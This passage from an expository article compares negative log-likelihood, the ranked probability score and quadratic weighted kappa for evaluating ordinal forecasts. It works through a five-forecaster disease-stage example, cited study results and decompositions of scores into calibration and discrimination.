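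QWK also penalises large errors heavily. Yannakoudakis and Cummins simulated 5,000 scores on a ten-point scale and made the errors fewer but larger, keeping the mean absolute error constant. As the errors grew, every coefficient with quadratic weights fell, while those with linear weights rose slightly. Most users want this heavy penalty for a medical test or an exam, where confusing the bottom grade with the top one is far worse than confusing neighbouring grades. Because QWK needs no probabilities, it also works for old records, commercial systems that report only a grade, and models whose probabilities nobody trusts.

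A panel that set standards for studies of medical measurement instruments chose weighted kappa as its preferred statistic for the reliability of ordered scores, with 67% of members in favour (*COSMIN Risk of Bias tool to assess the quality of studies*). Members objected that kappa is hard to interpret and depends on how common each outcome is in the sample, and they recommended reporting how often each rater used each grade. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a paper on scoring the separate qualities of argumentative essays, keeps QWK as its main measure because the field uses it, but adds accuracy within each grade and a rank correlation. Publishing the whole table of true against predicted grades would be better still. For three grades the table has only nine numbers, and readers can compute QWK, linear weighted kappa and exact agreement from it.

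## When the three measures agree and disagree

The table gives the expected scores of the five forecasters on all three measures, with ranks for NLL and RPS. For QWK, each patient's hard grade is the stage to which the forecaster assigns the highest probability.

| Forecaster | NLL | Rank on NLL | RPS | Rank on RPS | QWK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.943 | 1 | 0.170 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Overconfident | 1.454 | 4 | 0.253 | 5 | 0.5 |
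| Swapped | 1.359 | 3 | 0.215 | 4 | 0.5 |
| Near-zero | 1.539 | 5 | 0.176 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Base-rate | 1.089 | 2 | 0.210 | 3 | 0 |

NLL and RPS both rank the truthful forecaster first, and both place the base-rate, swapped and overconfident forecasters after it in that order. They disagree on the near-zero forecaster, which is second on RPS and last on NLL. QWK gives the same score to every forecaster except the base-rate one, which is last on QWK but second on NLL.

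### The near-zero forecaster

For a patient in group A, the near-zero forecaster gives stage 3 a probability of 0.0001 when the true probability is 0.1. The forecast is too low by a factor of 1,000, but by only 0.0999 in absolute terms. NLL depends on the ratios between forecast and true probabilities, while RPS depends on the differences between their cumulative versions. If the forecaster raised the 0.0001 to 0.01 and took the extra from stage 2, its NLL would fall from 1.539 to 1.088, about the same as the base-rate forecaster's. Its RPS would barely change, from 0.1762 to 0.1753.

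The multiclass Brier score ignores the order of the classes but ranks the five forecasters exactly as RPS does. Its excess scores are 0 for the truthful forecaster, 0.015 for near-zero, 0.080 for base-rate, 0.180 for swapped and 0.269 for overconfident. This confirms what the comparison with ordinal cross-entropy showed, that the order of the classes doesn't explain why RPS and NLL differ here. Order is still the usual reason for choosing RPS over NLL. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models*, for example, chose RPS for its confidence labels on the grounds that NLL treats all mistakes as equally incorrect.

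Whether the near-zero forecaster should rank second or last depends on who uses the forecasts. The clinics described earlier order a follow-up when the forecast probability of stage 3 is above a threshold. A clinic with a threshold below 0.1 should follow up everyone. It does so with the base-rate forecast of 0.3, but it misses group A with the near-zero forecast. A clinic with a threshold between 0.1 and 0.5 should follow up only group B. The near-zero forecast then gives the right decision for every patient, while the base-rate forecast gives the wrong one for half of them because it is the same for both groups. The NLL ranking of these two forecasters therefore suits the clinic with the lower threshold, and the RPS ranking suits the clinic with the higher one.

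The number of patients needed to tell the near-zero forecaster from the truthful one also depends on the measure. With 29 patients, the truthful forecaster has a 95% chance of getting the better NLL. The same chance of getting the better RPS takes about 140 patients, by a normal approximation. QWK cannot separate the two with any number of patients, because the two forecasters give each patient the same grade.

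### The tie on QWK

Any forecaster gets a QWK of 0.5 in this population if it makes stage 1 the most probable in group A and stage 3 the most probable in group B. QWK doesn't distinguish between these forecasters, although their NLL can be anything from 0.943 to infinity and their RPS anything from 0.170 to 0.300. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) describes the same limitation for the zero-one score and for similar scores whose decision threshold is not one half.

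The base-rate forecaster ranks last on QWK because it gives everybody the same grade, so its QWK is 0 under any decision rule that depends only on the forecast. It ranks second on NLL because, unlike the swapped and overconfident forecasters, it never gives a very low probability to a stage that occurs fairly often. In group A, for instance, the swapped forecaster gives 0.1 to stage 2, which has a true probability of 0.4. On RPS, the swapped forecaster is only slightly behind the base-rate one (0.215 against 0.210), because its error is between neighbouring stages and affects only one cut.

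Measures of hard grades and scores for probabilities can also disagree about single cases. *Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) studies whether a scoring rule ranks every correctly classified forecast ahead of every misclassified one. Neither the Brier score nor the log score does. For example, the most probable class is right if the forecast is (0.34, 0.33, 0.33) and class 1 occurs, and wrong if the forecast is (0.51, 0.49, 0) and class 2 occurs. But the second forecast has the better negative log-likelihood, Brier score and ranked probability score.

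| Forecast and outcome | Most probable class | Brier score | NLL | RPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.34, 0.33, 0.33), class 1 occurs | right | 0.653 | 1.079 | 0.272 |
| (0.51, 0.49, 0), class 2 occurs | wrong | 0.520 | 0.713 | 0.130 |

Ahmadian treats this as a problem when a score is used to choose which version of a classifier to keep, and studies misclassification penalties that remove it and keep the rule strictly proper. In experiments with ten classes, the classifiers selected with larger penalties tended to have better hard grades, but the trend could have been noise. If people will use the probabilities themselves, the ordering in the table isn't a problem, because the misclassified forecast gave the outcome a probability of 0.49 and the other gave it 0.34.

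### Where agreement is certain

Only the true probabilities achieve the best expected NLL and RPS, because both scores are strictly proper. The same argument covers some pairs of forecasters who both lack information. Suppose two doctors each give the correct probabilities for what they know, and one has all the other's information plus an extra test result. Given that doctor's information, their forecast is the true distribution, so no other forecast can have a better expected score under any proper rule. NLL and RPS therefore both rank the better-informed doctor at least as high in expectation.

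Averaging forecasts also helps on both scores. Kook, Götschi and colleagues (2022) recall in *Deep Interpretable Ensembles* that under any convex loss, such as NLL or RPS, the average of several forecasts scores at least as well as the forecasts do on average. The average can even beat every forecast in it. For example, NLL and RPS rank the near-zero and base-rate forecasters in opposite orders, but averaging the two gives a forecast for group A of about (0.425, 0.425, 0.150). Its NLL of 0.960 and RPS of 0.174 are better than those of either forecaster.

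Because of the same convexity, both scores improve when a forecast moves part of the way towards the true probabilities in a straight line. For example, moving the overconfident forecast halfway to the true probabilities lowers NLL from 1.454 to 1.031 and RPS from 0.253 to 0.191.

QWK has no such guarantee, and a small change in the forecast can change it sharply. With equal weights on the near-zero and base-rate forecasts, stage 1 is the most probable stage in group A by a margin of 0.00005, and the average forecast has a QWK of 0.5. Raising the base-rate forecast's weight to 51% makes stage 2 the most probable and lowers QWK to 0, while NLL and RPS change by less than 0.002.

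With two classes, the RPS of a single case is (1 − p(y))², where p(y) is the probability given to the outcome. Both this and the NLL, −ln p(y), fall as p(y) rises, so they always rank two forecasts of the same case alike. Their averages over many cases can still disagree. Suppose the true chance of rain is 0.7 every day, and one forecaster always says 0.88 while another always says 0.50. The first is off by 0.18 and the second by 0.20, so the first has the lower expected RPS. But the second has the lower expected NLL, which is 0.082 above that of a perfect forecast, compared with 0.115 for the first. Machete proves that such pairs always exist when one forecast errs towards certainty and the other errs a little more towards caution, as long as both errors are smaller than the probability of the less likely outcome. If the second forecast stays at 0.50, the two scores disagree for any first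 forecast between about 0.858 and 0.90.

Du gives an example with a continuous outcome that follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One forecaster's curve is too wide and another's is too narrow by the same factor. If the factor is 2, the excess log score is 0.318 for the wide forecast and 0.807 for the narrow one. The excess continuous ranked probability score is 0.092 for the wide forecast and 0.046 for the narrow one. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, gives both forecasts the same expected score. Du cautions that the example isn't meant to show that any of these rules favours wide or narrow forecasts in general.

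### Small errors

The difference between NLL and RPS is clearest when the errors are small. Write the forecast probability of class k as p_k = q_k + e_k, where q_k is the true probability and e_k is the error. The errors add up to 0, because both sets of probabilities add up to 1. For small x, ln(1 + x) is approximately x − x²/2, so each term of the excess NLL is

q_k ln(q_k/p_k) = −q_k ln(1 + e_k/q_k) ≈ −e_k + e_k²/(2q_k).

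When we add up the terms, the e_k cancel out and leave

excess NLL ≈ ½ × [e_1²/q_1 + ... + e_K²/q_K].

For RPS, let E_k = e_1 + ... + e_k be the error in the cumulative probability at cut k. Then, for errors of any size,

excess RPS = [E_1² + ... + E_(K−1)²] / (K − 1).

NLL divides each class's squared error by that class's true probability. RPS weights every cut equally, however rare the classes on either side. Suppose a forecaster has the right probabilities for group A, (0.5, 0.4, 0.1), except that it moves 0.01 from one stage to another. The table gives the exact excess scores.

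| Error | Excess NLL | Excess RPS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 moved from stage 2 to stage 1 | 0.00023 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 moved from stage 3 to stage 2 | 0.00066 | 0.00005 |
| 0.01 moved from stage 3 to stage 1 | 0.00063 | 0.00010 |

Errors that involve the rare stage raise NLL almost three times as much as the one that doesn't. Where the probability goes makes little difference to NLL. Moving it to the neighbouring stage is slightly worse than moving it to the far end, because stage 2 is less common than stage 1. The rarity of a stage makes no difference to RPS, and an error across two cuts raises RPS twice as much as an error across one.

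The measures disagree more as classes become rarer. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) compares the log score and the Brier score for an event with a true probability of 0.001. The forecasts 0.0001 and 0.0019 are both off by 0.0009, so they have the same expected Brier score. But the expected log penalty, beyond what a forecast of 0.001 would receive, is more than five times as large for the forecast that is too low.

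The approximation can be badly wrong for large errors. It gives the near-zero forecaster an excess NLL of 0.056, but the actual excess is 0.596. The squared term doesn't grow without limit as a forecast probability approaches zero, as the negative logarithm does.

NLL and RPS often agree on real models whose probabilities stay well away from zero. *CORDIAL* (Wang, Wang and Halgamuge, 2026) introduces a method for correcting the probabilities that a language model gives to star ratings or levels of sentiment, using only a few labelled examples. The paper compares this method with eight others on three sets of Amazon reviews and a set of video transcripts. The new method had the lowest NLL in 76 of 80 settings with between 5 and 100 labels. With 20 labels and the paper's main language model, it beat the strongest alternative by 0.024 to 0.057 on NLL and by 0.008 to 0.017 on RPS. Its accuracy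 was about the same, so a comparison based only on hard grades might have missed the improvement.

Wang and colleagues raised every probability below 0.0001 to 0.0001 before scoring, so the NLL for a single case could not exceed 9.21. The near-zero forecaster gives its rare stage this same probability. Even with this floor, the uncorrected language model had an NLL of 5.806 on the transcripts, which have seven levels of sentiment. A forecaster who gave each level the same probability would have scored 1.946.

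### Training on one measure and scoring on another

Researchers can also train a model with one of the three measures and evaluate it with the others. Haas and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction*, did this on 23 tabular datasets. They used 10-fold cross-validation, training each model ten times and testing it each time on a different tenth of the data.

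They used two training losses that take account of the order of the classes, a version of QWK that works with probabilities and the squared *earth mover's distance*. The second sums the squared differences between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and those of the outcome, so it equals RPS without the division by K − 1. They also trained a neural network and three tree-based models (CatBoost, XGBoost and LightGBM) on cross-entropy, and a version of LightGBM on softened labels, which give some weight to the classes near the true one. The table shows averages over the datasets, with RPS summed over the cuts and not divided by K − 1.

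| Model | QWK | RPS (sum) | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network, cross-entropy | 0.676 | 0.387 | 1.400 |
| CatBoost, cross-entropy | 0.693 | 0.345 | 0.982 |
| XGBoost, cross-entropy | 0.696 | 0.353 | 1.050 |
| LightGBM, cross-entropy | 0.649 | 0.368 | 0.991 |
| LightGBM, softened labels | 0.688 | 0.353 | 0.964 |
| Squared earth mover's distance | 0.686 | 0.335 | 0.892 |
| QWK loss | 0.696 | 0.409 | 1.250 |

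The model trained on the QWK loss tied with XGBoost for the best QWK and had the worst RPS. The model trained on the squared earth mover's distance had the best RPS and NLL, and its QWK was only 0.010 below the highest. The seven models make 21 pairs. NLL and RPS rank 17 of these pairs the same way and three in opposite ways, with one tie on RPS. QWK and RPS rank nine pairs the same way and ten in opposite ways, with two ties.

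Training a model on a score does not guarantee that it will do best on that score. Cross-entropy is NLL, yet the neural network trained on it had a worse NLL than every other model, including the one trained on the QWK loss. A likely reason is overfitting, where a network becomes too confident on its training data and then gives very low probabilities to outcomes in the test data. Haas and Hüllermeier deliberately did little tuning because they were studying how to measure uncertainty, not predictive performance.

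The differences between models are small compared with the spread across datasets, which has standard deviations of 0.22 to 0.30 for QWK, 0.21 to 0.28 for RPS, and 0.41 to 1.03 for NLL. Much of this spread presumably comes from some datasets being harder than others for all the models, so it doesn't mean that the differences are noise. But the averages alone aren't enough to tell whether a gap of 0.010 in QWK would hold on other datasets.

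### Why the QWK loss gives poor probabilities

Ordinary QWK needs hard grades, so it can't be used to train a neural network by small adjustments. The QWK loss, which de la Torre and colleagues proposed in 2018, fills the table of grades with probabilities instead. A forecast of (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) for a patient in stage 2 adds 0.5 to the cell for grade 1, 0.4 to the cell for grade 2 and 0.1 to the cell for grade 3. The rest of the calculation is the same and gives the *continuous* QWK. The loss is ln(1 − continuous QWK).

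In the three-stage example, the continuous QWK is 0.46 for the overconfident forecaster, 0.38 for the near-zero forecaster, 0.27 for the truthful forecaster, 0.05 for the swapped forecaster and 0 for the base-rate forecaster. A forecaster who predicts with certainty that everyone in group A is in stage 1 and everyone in group B is in stage 3 scores 0.5, the highest value anyone can reach using only the test result.

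For any population, a forecaster can attain the best possible kappa by putting all the probability for each case on a single class. The observed and expected disagreements are both weighted sums of the forecast probabilities, so their ratio either never rises or never falls along a straight line from one forecast to another, and its best value on that line is at one of the ends. Minimising the kappa loss can therefore push a model towards certainty, however uncertain the outcomes are.

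Kook and colleagues also conclude that the QWK loss is improper, but their numerical example is wrong. For true probabilities of (0.3, 0.4, 0.3), they calculate a loss of −0.693 for the honest forecast and −1.386 for (0.1, 0.8, 0.1). But if a forecaster gives every case the same forecast, the observed and expected disagreements are equal, so the continuous QWK is 0 and the loss is ln 1 = 0 for both forecasts. The loss can reward false certainty only when there are at least two groups of cases, as with the disease stages.

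Their experiments show the effect on real data, using neural networks trained to place photographs of faces in seven age groups and to predict wine ratings from chemical properties. The table compares an ordinary network trained on cross-entropy with one trained on the QWK loss. The RPS values here are averages over the cuts.

| Data and training loss | NLL | RPS | Continuous QWK | QWK of hard grades |
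|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, cross-entropy | 0.903 | 0.052 | 0.769 | 0.879 |
| Faces, QWK loss | 10.582 | 0.101 | 0.793 | 0.794 |
| Wine, cross-entropy | 0.948 | 0.062 | 0.375 | 0.532 |
| Wine, QWK loss | 5.713 | 0.094 | 0.566 | 0.575 |

On the faces, an NLL of 10.582 means that the network gave the correct age group a geometric mean probability of about 1 in 39,000. Equal probabilities for the seven groups would again have scored 1.946. RPS roughly doubled, while NLL rose almost twelvefold. This resembles the near-zero forecaster's result, except that here the RPS is also clearly worse.

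Judging by the last two columns, the networks trained on the QWK loss seem to have become almost certain of their answers. Continuous and ordinary QWK are equal if every forecast is certain, and for these networks they differ by 0.001 on the faces and 0.009 on the wine, compared with 0.110 and 0.157 for the cross-entropy networks. The QWK loss improved the QWK of the hard grades on the wine but worsened it on the faces, so on the faces even someone who cared only about QWK would have done better with cross-entropy.

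Kook and colleagues call it unfair by design to compare these models on NLL or QWK, since each was trained for a different goal. Their objection is reasonable if we want to know which training method is better overall. But the comparison is useful to anyone who plans to use the probabilities of a model chosen for its QWK.

Papers on new training losses don't always report enough to tell whether a higher QWK came with better probabilities. *Adaptive Margin Ordinal Loss* (2026), for example, proposes a loss that discourages models from putting probability on the middle classes when the true class is at one end of the scale. It reports a QWK of 0.594 on white wine ratings, against 0.530 for cross-entropy, and 0.735 on the ages of abalone, against 0.693. Its other measures include accuracy and absolute error but no score for the probabilities. Some probability on the middle classes is often correct,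 as for the truthful forecaster, who gives stage 2 a probability of 0.4 in both groups. Spreading predictions away from the centre can raise QWK without making them more accurate, so the new loss's probabilities could be better or worse than those from cross-entropy.

### Reservations about ordinal losses

Haas and Hüllermeier recommend cross-entropy when uncertainty matters, despite the good scores for the squared earth mover's distance. They tested how well each model's uncertainty estimates identified its mistakes by removing the most uncertain cases first and measuring how quickly the errors among the remaining cases fell, compared with removing cases at random and in the best possible order. Models trained on cross-entropy did better on this test than models trained on ordinal losses or softened labels. Most differences were statistically significant, and models trained on the QWK loss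 consistently did worst.

Their explanation is that ordinal losses push forecasts towards a single narrow peak. For example, they point out that a loss based on absolute distance is lowest for a forecast that is certain of the middle class, even when three classes are equally likely. This objection is valid for absolute distance and the QWK loss, but not for the squared earth mover's distance, which is strictly proper like RPS. It must therefore have done worse on the uncertainty test because of how the models learn from limited data. Haas and Hüllermeier suggest that this loss is weak in the tails, where cumulative probabilities differ little, which fits the mild penalty that RPS gives the near-zero forecaster.

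Assuming that a forecast has a single peak is sensible for only some scales. Haas, Killmaier and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Conformal Prediction for Ordinal Classification Using the Ranked Probability Score*, contrast age groups with doctors' opinions about survival in advanced melanoma. A person who might be a teenager might also be a child or an adult, so a single peak is sensible for age groups. But some doctors might expect a melanoma patient to live for less than a year, while others, influenced by the results of immunotherapy, might expect much more than five years. A forecast of the next doctor's opinion should then have two peaks.

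### Galdran's test with discarded images

Galdran also discarded cases, but to compare scores rather than models. For a given score, the test sorts one neural network's forecasts for the test images from worst to best, discards the images with the worst forecasts and calculates the QWK of the hard grades for the rest. It then repeats this with more images discarded. A good score should rank the bad predictions worst, so QWK should rise quickly as images are discarded. The result is summarised by the area under the curve of QWK against the share of images kept, where higher is better.

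One dataset had heart ultrasound images in three grades of aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve. The other had photographs of the retina in five stages of diabetic eye disease. Galdran repeated the calculations with *expected cost* (lower is better), which, like QWK, penalises distant errors more.

| Score used to discard images | Heart: area for QWK | Heart: area for expected cost | Eyes: area for QWK | Eyes: area for expected cost |
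|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 13.46 | 3.76 | 17.36 | 2.84 |
| NLL | 13.56 | 3.62 | 17.44 | 2.67 |
| RPS | 14.76 | 2.68 | 17.81 | 1.99 |
| Squared absolute RPS | 14.95 | 2.53 | 17.86 | 1.88 |

RPS beat NLL on both datasets and both measures, and the gaps are larger than the uncertainty that Galdran estimated by resampling the images. But QWK and expected cost are both sensitive to distance, which favours scores that share this property. Suppose that two patients are in stage 1, and their forecasts are (0.02, 0.97, 0.01) and (0.10, 0.10, 0.80). NLL is 3.91 for the first forecast and 2.30 for the second, so a researcher who sorts by NLL discards the first one earlier. RPS is 0.48 and 0.73, so a researcher who sorts by RPS discards the second one earlier. The first hard grade is wrong by one stage and the second by two. Discarding the second therefore reduces the squared error by 4, while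 discarding the first reduces it by only 1, so RPS does better in the test. If the test used accuracy instead, the two choices would be equally good, because each removes one wrong grade.

Galdran's examples from the eye images show the same difference. The forecast with the worst RPS put most of its probability on class 5, and the one with the worst NLL predicted class 2. The true class was 1 for both.

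The football simulations, in which one forecaster in each pair was perfect, were biased the other way, towards the log score. In both cases, which score did better depended largely on how the scores were judged. Galdran's test also gives little evidence of how well a score ranks competing models, because it uses only one model's forecasts. It supports using RPS to find images that a specialist should look at again, if distant errors matter most.

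## Calibration and discrimination: why both should be reported

The overconfident forecaster knows which group each patient belongs to, yet has the worst RPS of the five. The base-rate forecaster ignores the test and ranks third. One has useful information and states it badly, while the other has no information to state. A single score can't tell these two failings apart, but any proper score splits into parts that can:

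score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty.

*Uncertainty* is the score of the base-rate forecast. *Discrimination* is how much the forecaster's information would improve on that score if the probabilities were right. *Miscalibration* is how much worse the forecaster scores because the probabilities are wrong. Allan Murphy published the first such split in 1973, for the Brier score.

### Deriving the split

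Take all the cases that received the same forecast p, and let c be the frequencies of the outcomes among them. We can call c the *recalibrated* forecast. The average score of these cases is S(p, c), which is S(c, c) plus an excess. Averaging over all the cases gives

score = average of [S(p, c) − S(c, c)] + average of S(c, c).

The term in square brackets is the miscalibration. It is never negative under a proper rule, and under a strictly proper rule it is 0 only if every forecast matches the frequencies that followed it.

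Now let r be the base rates. S(r, c) is a weighted sum of the frequencies in c, and c averages to r over all the cases, so the average of S(r, c) is S(r, r). Therefore

average of S(c, c) = S(r, r) − average of [S(r, c) − S(c, c)].

S(r, r) is the uncertainty, and the average we subtract from it is the discrimination, which is also never negative. In *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026) prove the same identity for every proper rule on a finite set of classes.

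For RPS, miscalibration is the average squared gap between the forecast and recalibrated cumulative probabilities, and discrimination is the variance of the recalibrated probabilities across cases. For NLL, both are average Kullback–Leibler divergences, and discrimination is the *mutual information* between forecast and outcome, the average amount by which the forecast reduces the entropy of the outcome.

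In the three-stage example, four of the forecasters give one forecast to group A and another to group B, so recalibration changes all four sets of forecasts to those of the truthful forecaster. At the cut between stages 1 and 2, the recalibrated cumulative probabilities are 0.5 and 0.1. Their variance is 0.04, and the uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The other cut has the same variance and uncertainty.

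| Forecaster | RPS | Miscalibration | Discrimination | NLL | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 0.170 | 0 | 0.040 | 0.943 | 0 | 0.146 |
| Overconfident | 0.253 | 0.083 | 0.040 | 1.454 | 0.511 | 0.146 |
| Swapped | 0.215 | 0.045 | 0.040 | 1.359 | 0.416 | 0.146 |
| Near-zero | 0.176 | 0.006 | 0.040 | 1.539 | 0.596 | 0.146 |
| Base-rate | 0.210 | 0 | 0 | 1.089 | 0 | 0 |

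The uncertainty is 0.210 for RPS and 1.089 for NLL. The two scores rate the near-zero forecaster very differently, but only because they penalize its miscalibration differently. Its discrimination equals the truthful forecaster's on both scores.

Charpentier and Fernandes Machado also split the loss that remains after recalibration into two parts. One comes from information in the inputs that the forecast discards, and the other from uncertainty that the inputs can't remove. The base-rate forecaster's RPS of 0.210 consists of 0.040 from ignoring the test and 0.170 that no forecaster could avoid with this test alone.

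### Estimating the parts

Simple frequencies work in the example because each forecaster issues at most two different forecasts. Most models give nearly every case its own forecast. A case alone in its group gets a recalibrated forecast that puts probability 1 on the outcome that occurred, so its whole score counts as miscalibration. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, applied this method to rain forecasts for Frankfurt Airport, made by running a weather model 52 times. The forecasts had a mean continuous RPS of 0.75, all of which the method attributed to miscalibration.

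The traditional remedy is to put similar forecasts into bins, but the result can depend heavily on the choice of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan showed this with rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, in a 2020 paper also called *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*. Their plots of observed frequency against forecast probability differed drastically between 9, 10 and 11 bins of equal width. The 2023 *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* quotes a review's warning that the choice of bins "enables the analyst to fudge results".

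The 2020 paper proposes CORP, a method that avoids this choice by assuming that outcomes become no less frequent as the forecast probability rises. Among all recalibrations that satisfy this assumption, it picks the one with the best score on the data. This is *isotonic regression*, computed with the *pool-adjacent-violators* algorithm. Suppose a model gives five patients probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.7 of being in stage 3, and only the second and fifth are. The algorithm starts with the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0 and 1, ordered by forecast probability. Wherever a value is higher than the next one, it replaces both with their average. The second and third values become 0.5 each. That is still higher than the fourth value, 0, so all three become 1/3. The recalibrated probabilities are 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 1. The mean Brier score is 0.238 for the original forecasts, 0.133 for the recalibrated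 ones and 0.240 for the base rate of 0.4. The original score therefore splits into miscalibration of 0.105, minus discrimination of 0.107, plus uncertainty of 0.240.

The same recalibration is optimal for squared error and for log loss, so one fit works for both scores. The algorithm assumes that outcomes become more frequent as their forecast probabilities rise. If a forecaster's probabilities are informative but run in the opposite direction, it pools all the cases and gives a discrimination of zero.

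With five patients, most of this recalibration is noise. CORP fits the recalibration to the same data that it evaluates, which tends to exaggerate both miscalibration and discrimination. For example, if a forecaster gave 200 patients from the three-stage population random probabilities, all different and unrelated to their stages, the expected discrimination term would be about 0.005 on RPS, although the true value is 0. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) defends using the same data for both steps because the purpose is diagnosis. Anyone who wants to use the recalibrated forecasts needs to test them on separate data.

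For ordered classes, we can apply the method at each cut, treating "class k or lower" as the event, and average the parts over the cuts. This splits the RPS exactly, because the RPS is the average squared error at the cuts. For the five forecasters, the split reproduces the values in the table.

Arnold and colleagues object that this treats each cut in isolation. The recalibrated values may not form a valid forecast. Suppose that half the patients get the forecast (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) and are all in stage 3, while the other half get (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and are all in stage 1. At the first cut, the forecasts rank the two halves in the wrong order, so the algorithm gives everyone a probability of 0.5 for stage 1. At the second cut, the order is right, and the patients in stage 3 get a recalibrated probability of 0 for "stage 1 or 2", which makes their probability of stage 2 equal to 0 − 0.5 = −0.5.

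Their alternative recalibrates the whole distribution at once, by *isotonic distributional regression*. If one forecast gives at least as much cumulative probability as another at every cut, the recalibrated forecasts must keep that order. The miscalibration it measures is never smaller than the cut-by-cut value, and for the Frankfurt forecasts it was 0.34, compared with 0.16. The method's weakness is that many pairs of forecasts, like the two above, have no order because their cumulative probabilities cross. If few pairs can be ordered, the recalibrated forecasts come close to the outcomes themselves, and the original problem returns. Forecasts from a proportional odds model never cross, so the method suits them well.

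### Measures of ranking alone

The discrimination term still depends on the choice of score. The *concordance index*, or C index, depends only on the order of the predictions. Take every pair of cases with different outcomes. A pair is concordant if the case with the higher outcome also has the higher prediction, and discordant if it has the lower one. The index is

C = (concordant pairs + half the pairs with tied predictions) / (all pairs with different outcomes).

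Computing C requires a single number for each case, such as the mean of the forecast. In the example, the four forecasters who use the test all give group B a higher mean than group A. Of the 13,200 pairs of patients in different stages, 6,500 are concordant, 900 are discordant and 5,800 are tied because both patients are in the same group. Counting each tie as half, C is 9,400/13,200 = 0.712 for all four. The base-rate forecaster has only ties and scores 0.5.

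With two classes, C is the *area under the ROC curve* (AUC), the usual measure of discrimination. The ROC curve plots the share of events scored above a threshold against the share of non-events scored above it, for every possible threshold. *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves* (Gneiting and Walz, 2019) extends this to ordered outcomes by drawing one ROC curve for each cut, and summarises the curves by a weighted average of their AUCs, the *coefficient of predictive ability*. In the example the AUC is 0.738 at both cuts, so this coefficient is also 0.738. It is higher than C because pairs of patients in stages 1 and 3, which are easier to order, count at both cuts.

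*The leap to ordinal* (2022), a study of recovery after brain injury, notes that the two-class index has "no trivial extension" to ordered outcomes. *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (Edlinger, van Smeden and colleagues, 2021) uses another extension, the *ordinal C statistic*, which averages the indices for each pair of classes with equal weight. In the example it is (0.667 + 0.833 + 0.667)/3 = 0.722. The three versions are close here but could differ more on a scale with rare classes, so a paper should name the one it uses.

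Rank correlations use the same information on a scale from −1 to 1. Somers' D is the number of concordant pairs minus the number of discordant pairs, divided by the number of pairs with different outcomes. It equals 2C − 1, or 0.424 in the example. Gneiting and Walz show that if all the outcomes are different, C is a linear function of Kendall's rank correlation, and the coefficient of predictive ability is a linear function of Spearman's. In the example, which has ties, the usual versions of Kendall's and Spearman's correlations are 0.487 and 0.516.

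All these measures change with the mix of cases, as QWK does. Adding the 100 obvious stage 1 patients and 100 obvious stage 3 patients from the earlier example raises C from 0.712 to 0.926 and the discrimination term of the RPS from 0.040 to 0.155, although the predictions for the original patients are no better.

QWK combines discrimination with a kind of calibration of the grades, because it is a correlation multiplied by a penalty for grades whose mean or spread differs from that of the true classes. It also depends on the decision rule, whereas the C index uses the forecast means before any rounding. The truthful forecaster's C index is therefore 0.712 under every decision rule, while its QWK can be 0.5 or 0.

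### Repairing a forecast

Calibration and discrimination should be reported separately mainly because they are improved in different ways. Someone with a sample of known outcomes can correct miscalibrated probabilities without changing the model. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that replacing each forecast with its recalibrated version gives the best expected score that any function of the forecast can reach. But no function of the forecast can separate cases that received the same probabilities. That requires a different model or new information.

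Recalibration may need few cases. Suppose a hospital records the stages of 20 patients from each group and uses the observed frequencies as its forecasts. The expected excess RPS from sampling error is 0.17/20, or about 0.009. Recalibration would reduce the overconfident forecaster's RPS from 0.253 to 0.179 and the swapped forecaster's from 0.215 to 0.179. It would slightly increase the near-zero forecaster's RPS, from 0.176 to 0.179, because the sampling error would exceed the miscalibration. Recalibrating for NLL would need more care, because each group has a 12% chance that the rare stage doesn't occur among its 20 patients, which would make that stage's recalibrated probability 0.

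Models with many different forecasts need a recalibration with few parameters. Edlinger and colleagues describe one that fits the log-odds of the event at each cut as a linear function of the forecast log-odds, with intercept a and slope b. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too cautious. The slope is 0.36 for the overconfident forecaster and 5.4 for the swapped one. In this example, a and b at each cut are enough to recover the true probabilities.

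Recalibration should come after any averaging of forecasts, because an average of calibrated forecasts is usually miscalibrated. The truthful and base-rate forecasters are both calibrated, but their average for group A is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2), which is too close to the base rate.

The 2023 paper *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* shows how much the distinction can matter with real data. It compares next-day forecasts of whether a solar flare of class C1.0 or stronger (a peak above one millionth of a watt per square metre) would occur, over 577 days in 2016 and 2017. Always forecasting the base rate gave a Brier score of 0.211. Subtracting the discrimination term from this gives the score of the recalibrated forecasts in the last column.

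| Source of the forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration | 0.144 | 0.006 | 0.073 | 0.138 |
| Royal Observatory of Belgium | 0.172 | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.158 |
| Korean Space Weather Agency | 0.184 | 0.007 | 0.035 | 0.176 |
| Trinity College Dublin | 0.193 | 0.034 | 0.052 | 0.159 |

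The Dublin forecasts had the worst score, but after recalibration they would have been about as good as the Belgian ones and clearly better than the Korean ones. The gain would be a little smaller on new data, since the recalibration used the same days. The Korean forecasts were well calibrated, so recalibration would have improved them little. Their mean log score was infinite, and the split attributes all of it to miscalibration.

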